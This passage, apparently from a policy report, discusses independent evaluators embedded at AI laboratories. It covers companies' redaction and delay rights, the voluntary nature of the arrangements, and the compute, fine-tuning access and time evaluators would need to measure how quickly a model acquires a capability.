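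Outside evaluators need unusual access to measure acquisition speed, because they must train the model, not just question it. Some now work inside the laboratories. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

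Both arrangements are voluntary, and a company could end them just when the results became inconvenient. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to put evaluators inside laboratories and require outside testing. A legal right of access would help, but to measure acquisition speed, evaluators would also need computing power, permission to fine-tune and enough time before release. Clearing B against the $50,000 limit would take 10,000 expert-written examples, and an evaluator who got access two weeks before launch would not have time to collect them.
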